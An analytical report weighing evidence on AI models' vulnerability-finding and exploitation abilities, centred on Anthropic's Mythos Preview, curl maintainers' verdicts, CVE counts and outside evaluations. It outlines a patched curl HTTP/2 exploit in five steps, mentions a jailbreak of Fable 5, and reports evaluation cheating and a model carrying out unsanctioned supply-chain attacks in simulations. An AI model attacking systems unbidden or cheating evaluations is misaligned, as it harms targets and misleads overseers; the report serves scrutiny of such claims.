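Cisco scanned its entire product range with Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its chief security and trust officer, Anthony Grieco, said that this took 8 weeks instead of about 8 years, a speed-up of roughly 50 times. The 8 years is an estimate, because nobody had done the work the slow way. The speed-up also reflects only how much code Cisco scanned, not how many flaws it found.

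Techzine's *Post Mythos security is still very much pre Mythos security*, which reported Grieco's figures, gave most of the credit to the framework Cisco had built around the models. Its reporter wrote that without such a framework, Mythos would mostly create extra noise for security teams. Cisco has published the framework's specification, so other companies can try the method, but they can't check the result. Cisco has also used the model in its marketing. The page for one of its events, Cisco's *Glasswing*, opens with the slogan "You've seen the tip of the Mythos iceberg".

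### What has appeared since June

Since June, companies with access have published many patches but little about which tools found the flaws. The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* gives Microsoft's totals as 206 in June, 622 in July and 419 in August. With May's 137, the four-month total is 1,384, more than Microsoft's previous full-year record of about 1,250. In July, Microsoft described how AI scanning teams across the company worked together, which again makes it hard to isolate one model's effect.

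Oracle (2026) announced 945 security patches for August. Some flaws affect several products, so the number of separate flaws may be lower. Oracle had access to OpenAI's latest models as well as Mythos Preview, according to a trade-press article reposted on longform.social. Oracle had also moved from quarterly to monthly patches, so its totals are hard to compare with earlier ones.

Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reported that Google fixed 429 flaws in a single Chrome update on 3 June. A reader suspected that Mythos had found some of the flaws fixed in that month's updates. That is possible, but Google has its own models and security researchers.

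Cloudflare returned to the subject in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), again without a bug count. The post is partly an advertisement, because the defences it describes are built almost entirely from Cloudflare's own products. Cloudflare also claimed less than many headlines did. It said that a model attacking a well-defended target still has to probe and adapt, and often produces more detectable activity than a careful human attacker.

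Of the eleven launch partners, Palo Alto Networks has published a count of flaws, Cisco has published the amount of code it scanned, Microsoft has published totals that mix many sources, and the Linux Foundation has published an endorsement. In its May update, Anthropic cited no results from the Linux Foundation, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase or NVIDIA, although good numbers from any of them would have helped its case. Some of these eight may have reported results elsewhere. The update did mention that the model had helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

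### From 10,000 flaws to 129,000

Anthropic's combined totals include partners that have not published their own results. On 22 May it wrote that "we and our approximately 50 partners" had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. It is unclear from this wording whether the total included Anthropic's own open-source scan, in which the model had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Later in the same update, and again when it expanded the programme in June, Anthropic credited the 10,000 to the partners alone.

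If so, the average was about 200 per partner, and Anthropic said that most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare's 400 is consistent with that, but Palo Alto reported only 75 flaws of any severity. "Most" allows for exceptions, but the only launch partner with a public count is one of them. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by partner or say whose severity scale it had used. The choice of scale can greatly change the count, as in Palo Alto's advisories, where three flaws are serious on one scale and 20 on another.

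The October total is much larger. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported. That averages about 3,900 flaws each, so a few very large companies may account for much of the total.

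Partners that answered the survey reported 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, or 645,000. The programme had about 200 members after June, of which roughly 167 did not contribute to the survey. To reach 645,000, those members would need to have found about 3,100 flaws each, or 80% of the average for those that answered. This is doubtful, because about 150 members joined only in June and had less time to search, and organisations that found little had less reason to fill in a survey. The 129,000 is a better figure to quote, although outsiders can't verify it either.

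Punto Informatico also reported more than 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed only one flaw, that would be 7% of the total. The rate may be low because many of the flaws are minor, fixing them takes time, or one patch can fix many flaws.

CVE counts are a poor check on the figure of 129,000 flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November. But its count relies on CVEs that name Anthropic as the finder, and a company that uses Mythos Preview to find a bug in its own product may credit its own staff. Companies also differ in how many bugs they group into one CVE. Mozilla put about 105 bugs into each of its three grouped CVEs, while Palo Alto put about three into each of its own. At Mozilla's rate, 129,000 flaws would produce about 1,200 CVEs, and at Palo Alto's rate, about 45,000. Some browser makers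 don't assign CVEs to bugs that their own staff find.

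## Verdicts from maintainers and repeat tests with other models

Open-source maintainers can check Anthropic's claims in ways that most outsiders can't. They decide what counts as a vulnerability in their code and usually explain their decisions once a fix is out. The fullest record comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

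### One accepted flaw in 178,000 lines

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. One of the foundation's projects, Alpha-Omega, contacted Stenberg, who signed a contract and then waited for weeks without getting access. Eventually he accepted an offer to have someone who already had the model scan curl and send him the results. He described this on daniel.haxx.se on 11 May without naming that person.

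The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team worked through them for several hours and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the fourth an ordinary bug. The report also described bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with barely any false positives.

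He concluded that the hype around the model had so far been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools, though he said it might be a little better. He also noted that this was only one code base and that the model might do much better on others.

Stenberg disputed Mythos Preview's lead over other tools, not the danger from AI in general. In the same post, he wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws, and that projects that had never used one would probably find a huge number of them. If he is right, restricting a single model protects people less than Anthropic's announcement implied.

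### What other tools found next

The next release of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, breaking the record of 11 set in 2016 after a professional audit. Four were medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). While the team was still working on the release, Stenberg wrote that people had found the new flaws with AI tools, but none with Mythos, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. He called the focus on that model a distraction.

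AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, was credited with six of the 18. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's own tally, in which the next most successful AI organisation had three and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each. The tally doesn't show how the underlying models rank, because AISLE calls its system "model-agnostic" and could have used any developer's model.

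One of the six flaws AISLE found had been in curl since March 2001. If an application changed its client certificate, which proves its identity to a server, curl might still reuse a connection opened with the old certificate. The scan described in the May report missed this flaw, although the report listed connection reuse among the areas covered.

Stenberg's post was one reason for the record. AISLE (2026) says the post prompted a wave of research on curl. By late spring the project was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025.

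In September, AISLE claimed for a second time to have outperformed other companies' AI tools. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) recounts that Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. By the release on 2 September, curl's team had assigned CVEs to six of them, all rated low severity.

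This is better evidence than most vendors offer, because curl's maintainers judged the findings and Stenberg had published Mythos's result of zero before AISLE sent its own results. But "six to zero" exaggerates the difference. Mythos scanned the code after the team had fixed the flaws from earlier scans. AISLE also had long experience with the code. Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 October 2026 mentions an audit report on AISLE's work on curl over the past year.

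### The high-severity flaw in October

On 7 October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's next release would fix 22 flaws, one of them rated high severity. The release came out a week later and fixed 24 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*). Curl rated 23 of them low. The high-severity flaw was the first the project had published since October 2023.

According to *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026), Luna Tong of Anthropic found the serious curl flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg presumed that the scanner used Anthropic's AI models, but he didn't know which ones or how much of the work Tong had done herself.

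The flaw is a use-after-free in the code for HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. An attack works like this:

1. The victim uploads a file of about 135 kilobytes to a server that the attacker controls.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. Curl ends the transfer but accidentally keeps a pointer to its record of it. The application then frees the memory that held the record.
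4. While cleaning up, curl downloads more data from the server, and this data can land in the freed memory.
5. Curl follows an address stored there, which the attacker has now replaced, and runs the attacker's code.

The attacker needs to know how the victim's copy of curl was built and how it lays out memory, and has only about 23 bytes for the code. Stenberg therefore considered a successful attack unlikely and a crash much more likely, which is why curl rated the flaw high instead of critical. Tong's report and a package for reproducing the attack became public with the release. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reported no known attacks.

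This flaw had been in every release since February 2025, so it was in the code in May, when the Mythos report stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", and in August, when Mythos and Codex Security found nothing. AISLE had missed it too. The May scan was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's tools could find, though the company may have used a newer model by September.

### Forty-five claims, five vulnerabilities

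Curl then enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner programme. On 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

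In the last case, the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

The scanner's success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. It identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%. Anthropic's reviewers accept a similar share of its findings as valid, including some real bugs that a maintainer may never treat as a security matter. By curl's stricter standard, which counts only vulnerabilities, the rate was 11%.

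Curl had recently raised its requirements for a low rating, which partly explains why so few reports passed. The 11% was still below the 2026 average for vulnerability reports to curl. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He found the flaws so trivial that he would reconsider taking part if this continued.

### Was curl an unusually hard test?

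Many people responded to the May result by pointing out, fairly, that curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs, so the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos Preview searched the code.

But curl's June, September and October releases fixed 51 vulnerabilities between them. Some may have entered the code after the scan, but if even half were already there, the scan found about 4% of those. Years of careful work may well explain why nearly all of these flaws were minor, but not why the scan missed so many.

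A better excuse is that the set-up was weak. The report's note on method describes a person directing several copies of the model to read files and then checking each suspected flaw against the source code. It doesn't mention running test cases, which Mozilla's harness did for Firefox. How much effort the unnamed person put into the scan is also unknown. But Mythos had at least one more try by August, so a single unlucky run can't be the whole explanation.

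No other tool found all 51 flaws either. Many people found them over five months, and AISLE found at least 12. Anyone scanning in September also had an advantage, because they could learn from fixes that did not exist in May. Stenberg wrote in an October post on daniel.haxx.se that whenever curl announces a batch of CVEs, researchers give them to their models and look for similar mistakes. One of AISLE's June flaws involved HTTP/2 code touching memory that curl had already freed, and Tong's attack involves broadly the same mistake, though there is no evidence that the earlier flaw led her to the later one.

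Stenberg has reasons to play down flaws in curl. He says the project is personal to him, and a short list of flaws makes his work look good. His team is also overloaded, which gives it a reason to dismiss minor reports. But he published the high-severity flaw as openly as he had criticised Mythos. Since 26 October, curl has handled low and medium reports in public, so anyone can read all 45 from November and dispute the verdicts.

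The curl record is good evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview finds far more flaws than other tools in every code base. It is weak evidence about the model's ability to exploit flaws, since the May report was about finding them. Curl and Firefox are also not a representative sample of the hundreds of projects that have received reports from Anthropic. These two cases are well known because the projects' developers wrote about them in detail.

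### Other maintainers

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg's August comparison that he was "seeing the same for Linux as well" and had no idea what AISLE was doing differently. Fort quotes this reply in a post that advertises AISLE's audits, but Kroah-Hartman had posted it publicly under his own name. His reply supports the view that AISLE's system is unusually good. Its implications for Mythos Preview are less clear, because he gave no figures and didn't say how anyone had used Anthropic's model on Linux.

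Severity ratings offer a broader check. Echo, a company that secures software supply chains, looked at 27 of the flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan that had received CVEs by the time of its analysis. Help Net Security reported how the model's ratings compared with those from affected maintainers and independent scoring:

| Severity | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scoring |
|---|---|---|
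| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model rated 85% of these 27 flaws high or critical, while the other assessors gave those ratings to 63%. They disagreed most about which flaws were critical: the model rated eight that way, and the other assessors rated one. Garrity found a similar tendency in his larger comparison. But the assessors still rated most of the flaws high, so they were not dismissing the model's work. These flaws were among the first to get CVEs, and later ones may look different.

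Maintainers can also be wrong about severity, and databases often disagree with them. In June curl fixed a flaw that could make it use another person's saved password for the same server. *password leak with netrc and user in URL* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, gives curl's rating as low, while sec-certs' *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) lists the flaw as critical. Stenberg rejects CVSS, a general scoring system, and prefers curl's own four levels. Neither rating is simply a mistake, because curl's team considers how people use the program, while a general score may give more weight to the worst case.

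### Counting the CVEs

No public count shows how many CVEs Mythos Preview has earned. A CVE record may credit a person or an organisation, and it rarely names the model they used. Researchers have therefore counted credits to Anthropic, with very different results:

| Date | Who counted | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | VulnCheck | 1 | CVEs tied directly to Project Glasswing |
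| April | VulnCheck | 40 | CVEs crediting Anthropic or affiliated researchers |
| May | Anthropic | 88 | Patched open-source flaws with a CVE or GitHub advisory |
| November | Anthropic | 230 | CVEs for findings in its open-source ledger |
| November | VulnCheck | 442 | CVEs that it traced to Anthropic |

In April, VulnCheck searched the whole CVE database for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's research team, its researcher Nicholas Carlini, or Calif.io, a security firm working with the company. Only one could be tied to Project Glasswing. CSO, a security trade magazine, contrasted that result with the excitement about the model.

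The low count came too early to be evidence against Anthropic's claim of "thousands", because coordinated disclosure keeps most flaws private for weeks or months. It didn't support the claim either.

The counts remain too low even after the waiting periods end, because some flaws are fixed silently and companies credit others to their own staff. Anthropic's lists have gaps too. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted the company's best-known FreeBSD flaw and showed only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. He also counted ten undisclosed findings already past the 90-day window. The FreeBSD flaw has since appeared on Anthropic's dashboard, but on 2 November the dashboard still didn't list the high-severity curl flaw, which had been public for nearly three weeks.

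Findings by other Claude models and double counting also raise Anthropic's numbers. In November the company counted 733 identifiers, but some flaws have two, a CVE and a GitHub advisory.

Changes in how projects handle reports also affect the counts. Curl's maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports, so findings from that month had to wait. They have considered dismissing every low-severity flaw, but the CVE programme has an appeals process through which someone else could issue the identifier. Instead they are setting a higher bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so the same scan with the same model would have led to more CVEs for curl a year ago than today.

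Counting all CVEs avoids the problem of credit but makes the cause harder to identify. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the number of high and critical CVEs rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record after Anthropic's April announcement. This fits the claim that AI has changed the search for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was responsible, because OpenAI had its own programme and many researchers were using other models. The announcement may also have prompted people to search harder, as Stenberg's post did for curl.

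### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

A more direct way to test Anthropic's lead is to see whether other models can find the flaws it showcased. AISLE has claimed that small or open models could, and Marcus made a similar point in April. The usual objection is that finding a flaw is much easier when a model is pointed at the right function than when it has to search a whole program.

Spotting a flaw in a single function is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and a model flags 90% of flawed functions and 10% of sound ones. If testers show it one of the flawed functions, it will probably flag it and look as good as Mythos Preview. If they give it the whole program, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. A model that also flags 90% of flawed functions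 but only 0.1% of sound ones will raise about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms will be correct. Both models would get the same score on a test that used only flawed functions.

According to Schneier and Lie, researchers who examined models similar to Mythos found that AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible flaws that don't exist. A fair repeat test should therefore include functions without flaws, ideally the fixed versions of the vulnerable functions. A model that still reports the flaw after the fix has not correctly identified what made the original code vulnerable.

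This objection is limited, because software can feed a cheap model every function in turn, so nobody needs to point it at the right one. A good harness can also test each alarm and discard those it can't reproduce, so 999 false alarms would use computing time but nobody would have to review them. Such testing works best for flaws that make a program crash. It is harder for logic errors, such as curl reusing a connection after a certificate changes, because the program seems to run normally.

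AISLE's work on curl is a more convincing answer. Its system searched current code for flaws that nobody had pointed out, and curl's maintainers judged the results. But the work tested the whole system, including whatever AISLE's staff contributed, and Fort names neither the models nor the cost. AISLE's success shows that customers don't need Mythos Preview to find new flaws in well-checked software. AISLE may have used a large model, though, so we can't conclude that a small one would be enough.

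AISLE could settle how much the choice of model matters by repeating the search with only the model changed and publishing the maintainers' verdicts. If a small open model found nearly as much as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview would have done little to protect the public from this kind of search. Mythos Preview might still be much better at building attacks.

### Public release and the Fable 5 suspension

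Outsiders had less than two weeks to try Fable 5, Anthropic's public Mythos-class model, after its release in June. On 12 June, Anthropic said the US government had issued an export-control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The company disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*.

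The government cited national security authorities. In its statement, Anthropic referred to "the finding of a narrow potential jailbreak", a possible way around the model's safeguards. The company argued that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the government had not followed a fair, clear and technically grounded process.

The two sides had switched roles since April, when Anthropic warned that the abilities of Mythos Preview were too dangerous for general release. Now Anthropic was playing down a weakness in the safeguards meant to make a similar model safe. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because a jailbreak may unlock only a small part of what a model can do. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the problem "narrow", and outsiders would need the details of the jailbreak to judge whether it was.

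The directive is also poor evidence that the model was dangerous. It suggests that some officials took the risk seriously, but Anthropic's account of it includes no test results. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February, Anthropic said the Secretary of War planned to label it a supply chain risk, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An official who distrusted the company might have acted on weaker evidence than usual.

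The suspension was temporary, since Anthropic put Mythos 5 into a security product in August. Even with access restored, members of the public who test Fable 5 are testing the model and its safeguards together. If it fails to write an exploit, it may be unable to, or the safeguards may have stopped it. Security professionals who qualify for the wider access that Anthropic opened in October can more easily tell which.

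## Controlled tests by outside evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a trusted testing partner, so it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and measure what a model can do without them. It designs its own tests and sells neither models nor security products, so it has less reason to distort its results than most of Anthropic's partners do. But AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it depends on their goodwill for access.

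### The April tests of Mythos Preview

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI gave Mythos Preview in April. One was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts the puzzles into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. It says expert tasks typically require at least ten years' experience, and that no model could complete one before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

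Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps, so AISI also used a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to a full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

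Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten attempts about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as often.

The average number of steps is more informative because it counts partial progress. Counting only complete attacks treats a run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 as equal failures, even though the longer run shows much more skill.

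This average also has a margin of error. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Even if those seven had all stopped at the same point, the gap between them and the complete runs would give the average of 22 a margin of error of about five steps either way. Opus 4.6's average of 16 is just outside that range, but it is also uncertain. Mythos Preview was probably better at this attack, though much of its lead came from three runs.

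AISI noted that the range had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Other features of the test may have made the model look weaker than it was. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, while the model's performance was still improving. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is hardly evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

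In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have.

### The May retest and GPT-5.5

AISI later received a newer saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had, say, a 50% chance of finishing each attempt, a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

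Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) dates this to 7 April and says some early benchmark results came from a weaker internal version. Anyone who compared those results with other models' scores therefore underrated the model that partners had.

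OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. AISI published its GPT-5.5 evaluation within a month of Anthropic's announcement.

A comparable public model weakens the claim that Mythos Preview is uniquely dangerous. It also reduces what Anthropic could achieve by withholding Mythos Preview, because attackers may be able to use the public model instead. But it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is safe, since both models could be dangerous.

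The size of that reduction depends on OpenAI's safeguards. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could build exploits with OpenAI's default filters switched on. The filters blocked the model before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The trial used ordinary prompts, so attackers who tried to get around the filters might do better. Still, the public could not simply use everything GPT-5.5 was capable of. Anthropic had judged in April that no existing safeguards were good enough, while OpenAI was willing to rely on its own. AISI's ranges can't show which company was right.

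Some of AISI's other tests had become too easy to rank the two models, so a large difference between them could go unnoticed. Its puzzle collection includes six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

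### Three tests with Anthropic's support

Other outsiders used harder or different tests, with varying degrees of help from Anthropic. Anthropic invited XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), to assess Mythos Preview before the launch. XBOW published its results in May in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026). The *ExploitBench* benchmark (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Its main designers work at four academic institutions, and its co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

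| Test | Anthropic's part | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones | Gave access | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| XBOW's web test | Invited XBOW and gave access | 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6 | Somewhat behind Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench | Gave access under an agreement and ran the Claude trials | Full code execution on 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Supplied co-authors and helped run trials | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |

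XBOW takes open-source web applications with known flaws, runs them as live sites and counts a success only when the model demonstrates a working exploit. The 42% reduction is relative, so if Opus 4.6 had missed 20 of 100 flaws, for example, Mythos Preview would have missed about 12. When XBOW also gave both models the source code, the reduction was 55%.

One of XBOW's charts makes Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 look larger than it is, because it shows the odds of success (hits divided by misses) for a given amount of generated text, not the success rate. The Decoder puts the odds at around 11 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%.

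Ziegler also reported weaknesses. When XBOW asked models to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a customer's website, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. XBOW had, however, tuned its prompts for Haiku. Once XBOW accounted for cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model on its benchmarks, and giving GPT-5.5 more time was often the better choice.

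These criticisms make the praise more credible, but XBOW has an interest in the outcome. Its business is testing live sites, and it found that access to a live site mattered more than access to source code. The post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Outsiders also can't rerun the test, because XBOW keeps the benchmark internal.

### Why ExploitBench shows a much wider gap

ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and its patch, then measures how far the model gets towards a complete attack. Lee and Brumley divide the attack into five stages:

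1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of V8.
2. It triggers the flaw.
3. It gains some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox.
4. It reads or writes memory outside that sandbox.
5. It redirects the program and runs code of the attacker's choice.

For instance, the scoring program tests whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox by putting a random number there and checking whether the exploit returns it, so the model can't pass just by claiming success.

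Every model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use in each. Opus 4.7 reached the third stage on 12 flaws but never got past it. GPT-5.5 reached the fourth stage on two flaws and could also redirect the program on one of them. It ran its own code only when it had OpenAI's own tools, and then on a single flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws. Anthropic reported 21 in its own post, possibly because Lee and Brumley excluded two further runs per flaw for each Anthropic model.

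The comparison has two weaknesses. Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through its ordinary public service, where OpenAI's filters may have held it back. The filters can't have blocked it completely, because it reached the third stage on 13 flaws. Mythos Preview also cost about $204 per run, four times as much as GPT-5.5. Anyone can check the transcripts for the public models, but Lee and Brumley did not release those for Mythos Preview.

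ExploitGym produced a much smaller gap, and its main figures come from trials with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with those defences on:

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
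| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and 83% of GPT-5.5's. On defended V8, the setting closest to ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 17 to 3. The two benchmarks therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with or without defences.

ExploitGym's totals also exclude successful attacks that used a different flaw from the one the model was given, and there were many of these. The choice of flaw makes no difference to an attacker who has broken in. If every successful attack counted, Mythos Preview would have 226 and GPT-5.5 would have 210, narrowing Mythos Preview's lead to 8%.

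Wang and colleagues used AI judges to apply the rule. Two judges from different companies normally had to agree, but Claude alone judged the trials that Anthropic ran. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks that had used another flaw. At that rate, only about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. Mythos Preview also received a file of instructions that the other models did not get, which may have helped it.

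Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including these, into one index. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, which fits the results on defended V8. It was less sure about the model's advance in finding flaws, because the benchmarks for that skill had become too easy or did not exist. These tests therefore can't settle the questions that the Firefox and curl results raised.

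### Tests by the US government, and tests of Astra

In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published an assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6 in AISI's April comparison. The most capable US models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

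By then, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones. The two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, as often as the May version of Mythos Preview or slightly more. A capability only Mythos Preview had demonstrated in April was therefore no longer unusual in July. CAISI tested US models with their safeguards off, so these results don't mean that any customer could have launched such an attack.

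Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model. In another comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that pattern continues, withholding a closed model gives defenders only months to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

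CAISI had also published an evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. These reports include American models mainly for comparison, so they are of limited help in checking an American developer's warning. The Decoder reported in May that the US government was already testing Mythos Preview.

Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra, 86 out of 226 hard challenges, is outside evidence of what the model can do, though Irregular worked with OpenAI. On 28 September, AISI published a different kind of test, which found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

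Nobody had asked Astra to make these attacks, so the test reflects how the model behaves as well as what it can do. The two are hard to separate because the rate counts only completed attacks. A more skilled model can have a higher rate even if it is no more inclined to attack. The result supports concern about Astra, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's claim that the model can break into "many" hardened systems.

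### What access allows an evaluator to conclude

An evaluator's access limits how strong its conclusions can be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Better access can help evaluators avoid both missing dangerous abilities and overestimating them.

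The version tested matters, as AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview show. A developer that keeps training a model until release may give evaluators a version quite different from the one customers get. An evaluation should therefore identify the version tested, and the developer should confirm whether it is the one in use.

Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are active. Models still refuse some requests with the filters off, because developers also train them to do so. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks after OpenAI had lifted its filters, so it is unclear whether the model could have done them.

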